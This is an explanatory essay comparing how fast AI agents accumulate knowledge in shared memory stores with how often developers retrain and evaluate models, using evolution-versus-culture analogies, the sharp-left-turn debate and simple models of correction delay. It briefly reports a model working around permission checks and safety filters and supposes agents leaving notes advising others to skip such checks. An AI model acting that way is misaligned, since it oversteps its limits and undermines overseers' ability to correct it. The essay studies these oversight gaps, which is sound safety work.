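# How fast AI agents accumulate knowledge compared with how often models are retrained and evaluated

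## Learning inside and outside a model's weights

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model chooses actions, such as reading a file, running code or searching the web, and uses the result of each to choose the next. The model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, which developers set by training and then normally leave unchanged while the model is in use. Agents can still learn during that time by saving what they work out in a file. Another agent running on the same model can open the file the next day and start from there.

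AI systems can change after release at two different speeds. Agents can add to their written notes every few minutes, while developers take weeks or months to correct the model by retraining it and testing the result. The difference interests people who work on AI safety because retraining shapes how a model behaves and what it aims at. If agents became much more capable between retrainings, the developer's latest training and tests would fit them less and less well.

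### The life of one model

Claude Fable 5.1, a language model that the American company Anthropic released on 1 September 2026, was trained in the usual steps, starting with pretraining. In pretraining, the model reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. A training algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the one that actually came next more probable. After an enormous number of repetitions, the weights hold a great deal of knowledge about language and the world. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the training data for Fable 5.1 combined public web pages, public and private datasets and text generated by other models, and the model's knowledge runs to June 2026.

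A model fresh from pretraining can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, the developer has it answer questions and carry out tasks. People or programs grade the results, and the algorithm adjusts the weights again to make behaviour with good grades more likely. Some of this teaches skills such as programming. Alignment training shapes how the model behaves and what it aims at. Anthropic uses it to train Claude to act on the values described in a document called Claude's constitution. The company also pays workers to choose between answers and to try to provoke bad ones. All of this training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that the weights that keep a model safe are not separate from those that make it capable.

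Evaluation does not change the model's weights. During training, the developer saves fixed copies of the model, called snapshots, and tests them. Most of the results that Anthropic reports for Fable 5.1 come from the final snapshot. One group of tests checked whether the model could help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic judged that it could, but also judged, with some uncertainty, that it could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new kind of weapon. Outside testers examined the model too. A bad result has an effect only if the developer acts on it by training the model further, holding back its release or adding safeguards.

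Developers can use safeguards to make a correction without changing a model's weights. Anthropic offers the same model as Fable 5.1 for everyone and Mythos 5.1 for vetted users. The two have identical weights but differ in the filters that block risky requests about subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. A filter can stop an answer from reaching the user, but it doesn't change the tendencies the model learned in training.

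After release, a model's weights stay as they were in the final snapshot. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, and stresses that a released model learns nothing from its conversations with users. It adds that companies disclose little about how often they update their models. Releasing a successor does not change the older model's weights either. Anthropic released a successor to Fable 5.1 ten weeks later, on 9 November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), but customers can still use the older model unchanged. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page gives September 2027 as Fable 5.1's earliest retirement date, and the company has promised to preserve the weights even of retired models.

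Of these steps, only pretraining and post-training change any weights. The correction cycle is the time from one round of retraining, realigning and evaluating to the next.

### A note from one agent to another

Agents work in sessions. At any moment, the model can take into account only what is in its context window, the text it reads before producing its next output, including the instructions, the task and the files opened so far. The next session starts with an empty window. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying that on long jobs each new session "begins with no memory of what came before".

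The remedy is a store, meaning any place outside the weights where agents keep what they learn for later use. It may hold notes, code, or instructions for particular tasks. For example, Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets the model create, read, update and delete files that remain between sessions.

Suppose a web shop in New York uses agents to maintain its software. On Monday, one agent spends an hour on a payment test that passes every morning and fails every evening. It finds that the test server is set to London time, so for a few hours each evening the server's date is a day ahead of the shop's. The agent fixes the test and saves a two-line note about the clocks in a shared folder. On Wednesday, a second agent, in a new session, is given a delivery test that fails in the same way. It finds the note and fixes the test in five minutes.

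The output improved between Monday and Wednesday, although the model did not change. If we write the model as a function f with weights θ, the first agent started from f(task; θ) and the second from f(note + task; θ). The second input is longer because it includes the note, but θ is the same in both cases. If a third agent extends the note to cover the shop's warehouse in California, it builds on work it didn't do. Accumulation is growth of this kind, in which agents can do more because they build on knowledge that they or other agents saved earlier.

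Commercial products already work like this. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* stores memories as files, and several agents can use one store at the same time. A company can give all its agents read-only access to a shared store. A log shows which agent and session each memory came from, and developers can restore an earlier version or delete what they don't want.

An agent's document store is easier to repair than its model's weights. Somebody can delete a harmful document from the store, but nobody yet knows how to reliably remove harmful patterns from the weights, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out. Somebody still has to find the harmful document first. Training feedback corrects a model's behaviour by changing its weights, so it doesn't correct a note that one agent leaves in the store for another. The second agent reads text that did not exist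 when the developer trained and tested the model.

This hardly matters when the note is about clocks. But an agent could also write down that a certain permission check is slow and that the work goes faster without it, and later agents would read that advice. In its own monitoring, Anthropic caught Mythos 5.1 working around broken permission checks and safety filters, though these and similar cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. Because the note is an ordinary file, it would still be in the folder when the shop moved from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2.

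### From frozen systems to changing weights

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) classifies AI systems by where learning happens. It describes three levels of continual learning and contrasts them with frozen systems, which do not learn after release.

A frozen system handles every request as if it were the first. If you tell a recipe service built on such a system that you are a vegetarian, it may still suggest beef stew the next time you ask.

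In-context learning lasts for one session. If you tell ChatGPT that you're vegetarian, later recipes in that chat will leave out meat because your remark is still in the context window. Without a memory feature, a new chat won't include that information.

Storage-based learning carries over from one session to the next. A chatbot with memory saves the fact that you are a vegetarian and puts it back into the context window next week. The note about the clocks is another example, as are "agent skills", folders of instructions that an agent opens when a task requires them. Storage depends on in-context learning, since a saved note has no effect until the model reads it.

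At the parameter-based level, a system's parameters change while people use it. These are usually the weights, although Pacchiardi and colleagues also include changes to how an agent is put together. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of an imaginary programming assistant, CodeBot, whose weights change whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects one of its suggestions. After six months, CodeBot is no longer the model that evaluators tested, and nobody can open a file to see what it has learned. In January 2026 the Initiative wrote that such learning had not yet arrived at scale in the most advanced models. Pacchiardi and colleagues likewise describe it as a subject of research, whereas in-context and storage-based learning are widely used.

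Fable 5.1 with a memory folder has frozen weights but is not a frozen system, because what it does on Wednesday depends on what an agent wrote in the folder on Monday. Pacchiardi and colleagues represent this with a state z, which includes everything the system carries forward: earlier inputs and outputs, memories, and weights. The system draws its answer to an input x from a probability distribution p(· | z, x). In a frozen system, z keeps the value it had at release, so the same question always has the same distribution of answers. At the other levels, z changes with experience, so two copies of one model that serve different customers become different systems, and a test result describes a system only in the state in which it was tested. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore call for tests of how a system changes over time, in addition to tests of a single snapshot.

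Pacchiardi and colleagues do not count the release of a new version, or a single extra round of training ordered by a customer, as continual learning, because the system does not adapt continuously and by itself in either case. By this definition, Fable 5.2 is a product of the developer's correction cycle, not something that Fable 5.1 learned. In-context learning disappears when the session ends, so it cannot build up over weeks. Continual learning in the narrower sense, which continues after release and persists, begins with the store.

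### Genes, culture and the sharp left turn

Genetic and cultural evolution differ in speed in much the same way. Natural selection passes on information through genes. A gene that helps its carriers leave more offspring becomes a little more common in the next generation. Since a human generation lasts about 25 to 30 years, even a very useful gene needs thousands of years to spread through a population. Culture passes on information through imitation, speech and writing. A woman who discovers that soaking acorns removes their bitterness can show an unrelated neighbour the same afternoon, without any change to either person's genes.

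Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) that evolution and human learning share three ingredients: generating variants, selecting those that work, and open-ended accumulation on top of earlier successes. Unlike evolution, people can often judge an idea before trying it. Byrnes writes that mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics. He thought the AI models available at the time lacked the full combination, because whatever a model worked out in use lasted no longer than its context window. A shared store removes that limit, but it doesn't guarantee that agents choose well what to keep.

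When AI is compared with evolution, training corresponds to natural selection, weights to genes, and the store of knowledge outside the weights to culture. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) is the main challenge to this comparison. It describes evolution as a slow outer process that built a much faster inner one.

The hypothesis that Pope disputes comes from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) predicts a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system begins to work very well far outside the situations it was trained on, well enough to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, but its alignment fails to carry over. He argues that capabilities converge because systems can learn the same ways of thinking accurately from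 many different kinds of training, while nothing comparable pulls their goals towards the ones their developers wanted. He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that passed on their genes, and the apes evolved hunger and sexual desire as a result. Their descendants did not adopt genetic fitness as their goal even when they became clever enough to understand it, and they invented condoms. Soares adds that the turn does not require an AI that rewrites itself, and that good results on alignment tests beforehand would provide little reassurance, since he expects systems to pass such tests until the turn happens.

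Soares's argument is about a single system that makes a leap, and it doesn't involve stores. Culture comes up only in an objection that Soares reports and leaves unanswered, that perhaps humans overtook the other animals simply because they invented culture, and nothing that arises inside an existing culture can do the same. But agents with shared stores could build up something like a culture of their own, at the speed of software, on top of a model whose alignment dates from its last training. No single model would have to make a leap. Unlike natural selection, developers can read the stores, see trouble coming and retrain on purpose, and Soares concedes that such foresight gives them better chances than evolution had. How much it helps depends on how far the agents' learning can outpace retraining, and on how much of that learning the developers actually reach.

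## How much faster human culture moved than genetic selection

Quintin Pope, who argued against the sharp left turn in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, estimates that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. The estimate rests on a few lines of arithmetic. Researchers who measured how quickly artefacts and animals change found much smaller ratios, partly because they were measuring something different.

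### Learning that died with the learner

An octopus may spend a year learning how to open different kinds of shellfish. It dies at about the time its eggs hatch, so its young have to learn everything again. Pope describes animal life in general as a loop of this kind. Each generation learns throughout its life, and what it learned is lost when it dies. Some animals leave more offspring than others, which slightly shifts the species' mix of genes, and only that shift carries over to the next generation.

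Humans go through the same loop, except that each generation teaches part of what it knows to the next before it dies. A woman who discovers that soaking takes the bitterness out of acorns can tell her children, who can then spend their time working out how to grind and bake them. Pope compares this to knowledge distillation, in which developers train one model on the output of another.

Pope attributes the human leap to this extra step rather than to a sudden improvement in brains. Our ancestors' brains grew larger and more efficient gradually, but for a long time this made little difference to what the species could do, because what each individual learned was lost when they died. Brains had always learned far faster than selection could change genes, so once some of that learning was passed on, knowledge could accumulate at a rate much closer to the speed at which brains learn.

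To estimate the difference, Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second, an update being one small change in what it has learned, and that a generation lasts 20 years. Twenty years is about 630 million seconds, so one brain makes roughly 1.26 billion updates, which Pope gives as 1.2 billion. Selection takes a single step in the same time. Pope then supposes that only one ten-thousandth of what a generation learns enters the lasting culture:

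2 updates per second × 630,000,000 seconds × 1/10,000 ≈ 126,000

So culture takes more than 100,000 steps for each step of selection.

This is a count of steps. It gives a ratio of speeds only if one brain update is worth as much as one generation of selection, and the two are very different things. An update might slightly correct your idea of how heavy a cup is, whereas a generation of selection reflects who lived, died and had children in a whole population. Pope thinks the assumption is a cautious one, because the brain is probably the better learner step for step, but doesn't measure either. If b is the useful information in one update and s is the information that selection adds in one generation, the ratio becomes

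126,000 × b/s

Culture is 126 times faster than genetic selection if b is a thousandth of s, but barely faster if b is a hundred-thousandth of s.

The one in 10,000 figure is also a guess, and the calculation covers only one brain. A thousand people together would learn more than one person, though most of them would be learning the same things, such as how to walk and talk.

### How much selection can add in a generation

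Nobody has measured b, but geneticists have been trying to work out s for decades. They express it in bits, where one bit is the information needed to halve the number of possibilities.

If each pair of animals in a stable population has 16 offspring, on average only two can survive and breed. Going from 16 to two means halving the number three times, so selection can add at most three bits per generation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses this example in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. He estimates that mammals undergo roughly one bit of selection pressure per generation, shared among all the genes under selection in the whole population. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a general form of the limit, in which selection with N offspring per pair adds at most about log₂(N/2) bits per generation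 in the long run, counting only information that affects the animals' bodies or behaviour.

The geneticist Motoo Kimura had arrived at a similar figure in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961). He started from the fitness that a species loses while a better gene replaces an older one, and put this loss at 0.199. Dividing it by the natural logarithm of 2 gives about 0.29 bits per generation. Kimura estimated that animals have gained about 100 million bits, or about 12 megabytes, in this way since the Cambrian period began 500 million years ago.

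The physicist David MacKay thought that sex made selection much faster. In MacKay's model, as Worden describes it, an animal's fitness is the number of good genes it has. Each child receives a random mixture of its parents' genes, so some children get many more good ones than others, and only the better half of the children breed. With a genome of G bits, average fitness rises by roughly √G bits per generation. Worden takes the human genome to be 100 million bits, which gives a rise of up to 10,000 bits per generation.

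Worden rejects the model because the effects of real genes don't simply add up. A cell makes many substances through a chain of reactions, each of which needs its own enzyme. If one enzyme fails, the whole chain fails, so having nine good genes out of ten may be no better than having none.

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit, which doesn't depend on fitness adding up. They imagine a population evolving many times over, with and without selection. The more selection changes the likely outcomes, the more information it has added. They show that the gain in one generation is at most

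k × N × C

Here N is the population size, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction in which selection acts on both parents. C measures how unequally individuals reproduce. It is the sum of x × w × log₂ w over all genotypes, where x is the share of the population with a genotype and w is that genotype's fitness relative to the average. For example, if half of a population has 10% more offspring than average and the other half has 10% fewer, C is about 0.007. A sexual population of 10,000 could then gain at most about 145 bits per generation.

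This limit is so much higher than one bit because weak selection can slightly improve the odds of the better variant at thousands of places in the genome at once, and the small gains add up. Strong selection on a single gene is much less efficient, which Hledík and colleagues say is why older calculations gave such low limits. In their human example, a population of 10,000 and a C of 0.03 allow 600 bits per generation. At that rate, selection could specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. They think this is unlikely to have happened, because some of the selection was probably strong and changing conditions could have reversed earlier gains.

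Researchers disagree even about what "information" means. A common method counts the places in the DNA where a change would harm the organism and allows two bits for each. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, describe a model in which this method greatly overestimates the information. In the model, the effect of every place in the genome depends on all the others. A genome with five million places stops evolving after only about 17 helpful mutations, because by then any single change would do harm. The method gives a total of ten million bits, although selection shaped almost none of the sequence.

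Pope's ratio depends heavily on these figures. Culture is 126,000 times faster than selection only if selection adds one bit per generation and every brain update, twice a second, yields one useful bit. If selection adds 600 bits per generation and an update still yields one, the ratio falls to 210. With MacKay's 10,000 bits, it falls to about 13. One useful bit per update may well be too high an estimate, since much of what people learn in a day is details such as where they left things.

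### Arrowheads, pop songs and finches

In *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, Perreault (2012) compared 573 rates of change in human technologies with 503 rates in animals. The technology rates came from archaeological studies, mostly in North America, and each measured change in a single dimension, such as arrowhead length, pot thickness or the depth of a house dug into the ground. The animal rates measured change in the bodies of living and fossil animals.

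Perreault expressed the rates of change of both technologies and animals in darwins. One darwin is the rate at which a trait grows or shrinks by a factor of about 2.72 in a million years. The technologies averaged 4,709 darwins and the animals 3,187, but these averages combine rates measured over very different lengths of time. Both kinds of trait seem to change faster when measured over short periods. For example, a bird's beak may get bigger one year and smaller the next, leaving little net change after a century.

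Perreault therefore fitted a statistical model that compares biological and cultural change over the same length of time. Over one year, a typical animal trait changes by about 1.5% and a typical technology by 2.2%, which makes culture 1.5 times as fast. Over 1,000 years, the figures are about 6% and 42%. Culture is 5.7 times as fast over that period when measured in darwins, a logarithmic unit for the rate of change.

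Many of the animals breed far more quickly than people, so selection has more chances to act on them in the same number of years. Perreault also calculated the change per generation, taking a human generation as 20 years and leaving out the fossils. The published coefficients imply that culture changes about 35 to 42 times as fast per generation, depending on the length of time. This range is rough, because the error given for one of the coefficients is too large to fit the significance that Perreault reports.

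The true ratio could be higher, because Perreault's method tends to miss the fastest cultural change. If the pots at a site suddenly look quite different, archaeologists often can't tell whether the potters changed their methods or other people moved in. Perreault used only cases where the same population seemed to have stayed in place.

*The pace of modern culture*, published in January 2020 by Ben Lambert, Armand Leroi and colleagues, found that modern culture changed at about the same pace as wild animal populations. According to Scientific American's *Pop Culture's Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution*, the team examined 17,094 American hit songs, 2,210 car models, 2,203 nineteenth-century novels and 170,577 *British Medical Journal* articles. They followed many traits in each group over about 50 or 60 years, such as loud guitars in songs, engine power in cars and grief in novels,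 and compared them with well-known studies of wild animals, including the scarlet tiger moth and the finches of the Galápagos Islands.

Much of the disagreement is about which animals to compare with human culture. Biologists had picked those moths and finches because they hoped to see evolution happen within decades, and the study treats their rate of change as close to the upper limit for animals. They have a new generation about once a year. In Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020), Perreault objects that the comparison should be with a species that breeds as slowly as we do. If human culture changes as fast as moths, it changes far faster than human genes. Leroi agrees that even the slowest cultural objects in the study change faster than human biology, but thinks the moths are a fair comparison for pop music because a song can inspire others within about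 a year.

The result also depends on which cultural objects are measured. The researchers had no suitable data on computers or mobile phones, and Leroi told Inside Science that computers almost certainly evolve very fast compared with animals.

These measurements don't directly test Pope's figure of 100,000, because they track how fast culture changes, not how fast knowledge accumulates. Arrowheads can get shorter for a century without anybody learning anything new. Guitar rock goes out of fashion and comes back, as Leroi points out in Scientific American, but musicians know how to play it all along. Knowledge can also grow while artifacts stay the same, as when a village learns which plants are poisonous but keeps making the same pots. The measurements do support the weaker claim that human culture changes faster than human genes, but how much faster knowledge accumulates is still a guess.

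### Why only humans took off

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that Pope's account of the loop is wrong about animals. Many species pass on something besides their genes. Beavers leave dams behind, mothers give their young useful microbes, and young animals learn by imitating their parents. In some regions of a monkey's brain, about a tenth of the neurons respond both when the monkey moves its hand and when it sees another do the same. Kulveit takes this as a sign that monkeys can learn a great deal by watching. If so many species can pass on learning, and doing so is as valuable as Pope says, it is strange that only one of them began accumulating knowledge quickly.

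Pope replied that the channels Kulveit lists are saturated: they already carry about as much as they ever will. A saturated channel gives every generation the same advantage over what its genes alone would provide, whereas an expanding channel changes the rate of growth because each generation can pass on more than the last.

Suppose that young apes learn nine tenths of the tricks their parents know, and that each generation invents one new trick. The number of tricks levels off at ten, because at that point each generation loses one trick and invents one. If the young learned all of their parents' tricks, the number would grow by one every generation without limit.

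Kulveit doubted that animals already learn as much from each other as they can. A young monkey could probably pick up far more by watching than it does, so something other than ability must hold it back, perhaps that further learning isn't worth the effort. Kulveit suggested that human culture may have depended on a particular discovery, such as symbolic language, that let many brains work on the same problems at once. People have taught apes some sign language, which Kulveit took as a hint that a brain can be ready for such a discovery long before anyone makes it.

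The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If the human leap came from no longer wasting a huge amount of learning, we can check whether AI systems waste learning on the same scale. If it depended on one small discovery, it would have been much harder to predict. The apes in the example know ten tricks if they pass on 90% and 100 tricks if they pass on 99%, and there is no limit if they pass on everything. Someone who watched them improve from 80% to 90% would have had little reason to expect that.

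Pope answered that wasted learning only has to be a necessary condition for the leap, and that other conditions may also have been necessary. This claim is easier to defend, but Kulveit pointed out that we can learn less about AI from it because Pope didn't name the other conditions. Pope had not set out to explain why humans were the exception.

### What AI training does differently

Pope argues that AI training has no comparable waste. To copy evolution, a developer would have to start a vast number of models from scratch, let each learn for billions of steps, delete them all, make one small change to the design and begin again. Developers instead put most of their computing power into one long training run, and what the model learns stays in its weights. If no learning is lost between steps, finding a way to preserve it can't produce a sudden gain.

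Pope's main example is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. OpenAI predicted parts of its performance from smaller models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. Pope doubts that all the work of tuning the design and the training method used as much computing power as the final run. Researchers have also deliberately built systems in which one learning process runs inside another. In one, Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, the inner process used 10 to 40 times as much computing power as the outer one, which is still far below a billion times as much. Other researchers later got about the same results with almost none of the inner process.

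Developers train each new model from scratch, so they throw away the computation that went into earlier ones. Pope considers this a small loss because each leading model uses several times as much computing power as the one before. If every training run used ten times as much as the last, all the earlier runs together would equal only about 11% of the newest one's computation.

Pope names two further differences between natural selection and AI training. Developers can supervise a model and change its training, whereas natural selection doesn't correct an animal when it learns something that will harm its chances of reproducing. Developers can also train a model directly on the behaviour they want, but the rewards that guide a brain's learning, such as the taste of sugar, don't depend on whether the animal leaves descendants.

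Pope answers Soares's argument about contraception in the same way. Soares treats modern people as if evolution had trained them in one environment and then released them into another. But each person's brain starts learning afresh and continues throughout life, so people today and people in the Stone Age are more like two separate training runs. In Pope's view, the difference in their behaviour is therefore weak evidence about whether a model will keep its goals when it meets something new.

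Pope concludes that forecasts of AI progress should not use evolution at all, even as an illustration, though he allows that progress could become very fast by other routes, such as AI doing AI research. The argument is convincing for training, where the model keeps what it learns, but less so for deployed agents. Kulveit points out that GPT-4 forgets a new explanation as soon as the user opens another chat. An agent without a memory store loses what it learns, much as the octopus does.

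A store could therefore do for agents some of what culture did for people. The gain might be smaller, because a model has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing before its first session, while the first people to teach their children had no writing to learn from.

Pope suggests that developers can check whether they have accidentally recreated the conditions of evolution by looking for a part of the system that updates its parameters about a billion times as often as the main training process does. Notes in a shared folder are not parameters, so a developer who followed this advice literally would never check them.

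## How to measure the gap for AI

Pope advises looking for a process that updates a billion times as often as training. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, asks why the number has to be so large. His *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023) argues that the faster process only has to be strong enough that the slower one can't keep it in check. On this view, the necessary ratio varies by case, so ten to one might sometimes be enough and a thousand to one might sometimes be too little.

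Mowshowitz points out that natural selection still acts on human culture. A monastery whose monks have no children can grow only by recruiting, which limited the size of such communities. When culture changed slowly, selection kept it roughly in line with reproduction. Genes spread no more slowly today than in the Middle Ages, but culture now changes too fast for selection to correct it well enough, and far more people live in cultures that are bad at producing children.

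Pope replied in the comments that the billion applied to a narrower claim about what it would take to repeat the human leap by the same mechanism. Mowshowitz still didn't see why the billion mattered. They were partly answering different questions. Pope's number helps explain how suddenly capabilities rose, but we can't use it, or his estimate that culture moves 100,000 times faster than genes, to work out how far culture can drift before selection corrects it.

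### Ev's long absence

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes replaces evolution with a fictional designer called Ev. She creates humans 100,000 years ago and wants each of them to spread their genes as well as possible. She gives them brains that learn throughout life and drives such as an aversion to pain and a liking for sugar. She tests a few groups in the Africa of the time, adjusts the design until they do well, and leaves.

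When Ev returns in 2025, people have the same brains and drives, but they drink Coca-Cola, play video games and take birth control pills. The drives served their purpose only in the old environment, as in Soares's example of condoms. Byrnes writes that if people cared about their genes directly, they would bid their life savings for the chance to be a sperm donor.

Ev had also designed wasps and trees, and had left each of them alone for 5,000 generations, about as many as humans have in 100,000 years. They sometimes surprised her too, usually because the climate had changed or a new species had arrived, but only humans had accumulated so many inventions of their own. A long absence is therefore harmless if little accumulates during it.

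Byrnes takes seriously the objection that developers can watch their systems much more closely than Ev did. He doubts that tests before release can give much confidence about a system that keeps discovering new options, but thinks supervising it while it runs could make a big difference. He is less sure that this supervision will last, because people were still judging the AI's ideas and deciding what to build on when he wrote, and he expects later systems to do this themselves.

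One reader suggested that alignment methods that work on one model will probably work on the next if it is only 10% more capable. Byrnes answered that humans became vastly more capable without any change to their brains. For AI agents, growth of that kind would take place in their knowledge store, so comparing one model with its successor would miss it.

*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* (2025) describes Ev's absence as "slack", the room a fast learning process has before a slower one corrects it. The post suggests measuring slack by counting the steps a model takes between rewarded actions, but leaves the question open. A model that gets feedback on every output would have little slack, while a system that chooses its own training data and changes how it learns could have a lot. A commenter objected that such a measurement wouldn't settle the dispute. Pope's side might concede if there were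 a lot of slack, but finding only a little wouldn't satisfy Soares's side, because they also disagree about what humanity can and will do.

The slack between how fast an AI agent accumulates knowledge and how often its model is retrained or evaluated is easier to measure in two parts: how much the agent learns between rounds, and how much of that knowledge each round can examine or change. The time between rounds isn't enough on its own. For example, a hedge that grows every minute and is cut twice a year goes about 260,000 minutes between cuts, but whether it blocks the path depends on how far it grows in that time and whether the gardener can reach the back.

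The ratio of the two speeds compares how often agents add to their stored knowledge with how often developers correct the model. The uncorrected gain is the capability agents have accumulated that developers have not yet accounted for in training or evaluation. Coverage is the share of the accumulated knowledge that a round of retraining or evaluation accounts for.

### Waiting for the next correction

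A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how these quantities are related. Suppose a developer saves a snapshot of an agent system, including its store, every T days. The developer then tests the snapshot, retrains the model and releases the corrected version D days later. Assume for now that each round takes everything in the store into account.

Suppose the developer saves a snapshot every 60 days (T) and releases the corrected model 30 days after each snapshot (D). Releases are then 60 days apart, close to the ten weeks between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. Snapshots on days 0 and 60 lead to releases on days 30 and 90. If an agent writes a note on day 1, just after a snapshot, the wait is 89 days. For a note written on day 59, it is 31 days. The wait for new knowledge is therefore at least D days and at most T + D, which here means 30 to 90 days.

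Engineers use the same arithmetic for networks in which, for example, cars keep reporting their positions to each other. Yates, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Age of Information*, define the age of a receiver's information as the time since the sender produced the newest report to arrive. The age rises steadily and drops whenever a fresher report comes in, so a graph of it looks like the teeth of a saw. Each peak equals the time between two reports plus the delivery time, a sum that also appears in *Statistical Age of Information* (2024). With D fixed, the average age is

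D + (average of T²) / (2 × average of T)

This gives an average age of 60 days for the regular schedule above. If the developer alternated between gaps of 20 and 100 days, T would still average 60 days, but the average age would rise to about 73 days and the highest peak to 130. For the same number of snapshots, corrections are older on average under an irregular schedule than under a regular one.

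Taking snapshots more often can also make releases more out of date. Yates and colleagues explain that a sender who reports as fast as possible may leave the receiver with older information, because reports queue up in the network. Suppose that one team needs 30 days to test and correct each snapshot, and the developer saves one every 20 days. Each snapshot then waits ten days longer than the one before, and the tenth is released 120 days after it was saved.

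Retraining also requires training infrastructure, risks making the model forget what it knew, and calls for a new round of evaluation and safety work for every update, according to *Learning on the Job* (2026), which describes a shared memory system for agents. Chan (2026), in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, also calls this forgetting a key challenge. Saving a note avoids all of these problems, which is a large part of its appeal.

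### How much can grow in 90 days

If accumulated capability doubles every d days, the uncorrected gain just before a release is a factor of

2^((T + D)/d)

If capability doubles every 30 days, it grows eightfold in 90 days. If it doubles every 180 days, it grows about 1.4-fold in the same period. If the agents write a note every ten minutes in both cases, they write 8,640 notes between snapshots, so the ratio of the two speeds is the same and only the uncorrected gain differs.

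The table shows what happens when the developer shortens one of the two delays.

| Days between snapshots (T) | Days until release (D) | Largest gain, doubling every 30 days | Largest gain, doubling every 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 8-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 30 | 30 | 4-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 1 | 30 | 2-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 60 | 1 | 4.1-fold | 1.3-fold |

Even daily snapshots leave a twofold gain if testing and retraining take a month.

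To say that capability has doubled, we need a unit, such as the number of failing tests that the web shop's agents can fix in a day. An eightfold gain in that number would worry nobody. A much smaller gain could matter if the system was already close to a dangerous ability at the snapshot. Suppose evaluators find a system at 80% of the level at which it could break into a company's network unaided. If its capability doubles every 180 days, it reaches that level 58 days after the snapshot, about a month before the next snapshot leads to a release. If it doubles every 30 days, it reaches that level in ten days, while the evaluators are still testing.

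Growth may also be steady. Suppose that a system starts at 100 points on some test, gains one point a day, and has a snapshot taken every 90 days. The uncorrected gain never exceeds 90 points, and it shrinks relative to the system's score. In the first 90 days the score rises from 100 to 190, a gain of 90%. In the 90 days after the day-360 snapshot, it rises from 460 to 550, a gain of about 20%.

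Growth may also level off. Suppose that a store can at most double the system's score, from 100 to 200, and that the agents close half of the remaining distance every 30 days. They reach 187.5 after 90 days, so the first correction comes after most of the learning is over. After a snapshot on day 180, the score rises by less than 1% in the next 90 days, and even a year's delay would hardly matter. The shop's agents might follow this pattern, since the software has a limited number of quirks to discover. If the shop opened a branch in Japan, the agents would have new things to learn and the score would start to rise again.

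Engineers find a similar contrast when they track systems using old measurements. Yates and colleagues report that, for one standard class of systems, the tracking error levels off as the measurement ages if the system is stable, but grows exponentially if it is unstable. An hour-old measurement still gives a good estimate of a heated room's temperature, but is useless for estimating the angle of a pencil balanced on its tip.

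Nobody has settled which curve agents follow. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that evaluators study whether a system's capabilities can grow indefinitely and, if not, how high they can go. One reason to expect a ceiling is that the model's weights limit what an agent can do with its notes. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) consider a broader form of this argument as an objection to their own position in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*. They concede that the model still matters a great deal, since many of the most impressive agent systems used models at or near the frontier. But they reply that more people can reach dangerous capabilities as the general level rises, even if the ceiling stays the same.

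### Knowledge that no correction reaches

So far the model has assumed full coverage. Suppose instead that agents add 100 notes a day and that each round of correction takes only 80 of every 100 into account. The developer deals with those 80 sooner or later, but the other 20 stay in the store and the agents keep using them. If the share of notes that the developer covers is c, the number not yet taken into account just before a release on day t is

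100 × c × (T + D) + 100 × (1 − c) × t

The first part depends on the schedule and stops growing, while the second depends on how long the agents have been working. With T = 60 and D = 30, just before the release on day 390, 7,200 notes have yet to be corrected and 7,800 never will be, for a total of 15,000. If the developer cut both T and D to a single day, making the cycle 45 times shorter, the first number would fall to 160 but the second would still be 7,800, so more than half of the total would remain.

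Agents could limit the number of notes outside coverage by deleting old ones. If they deleted every note after 100 days, the number would stop growing at 2,000, but they would also lose useful notes, including the one about the clocks. Exponential growth makes the problem worse. If capability doubles every 30 days and a fifth of each day's gain falls outside coverage, the uncovered part soon doubles every 30 days too, however often the developer retrains.

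A count of notes is a poor measure of danger, since the 20 that the developer misses could be trivial or could be the ones that matter most. Goemans and colleagues, of Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, give reasons why tests before release miss some gains. One reason is that outsiders may find a better way to use a model than its developer did, and the method then spreads freely. Another is that some organisations hold assets that the developer cannot see. For example, a government could combine a model with classified data on software flaws, and no outside tester could repeat the experiment. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training computation would. A company's private store of notes can create the same problem for the developer on a smaller scale.

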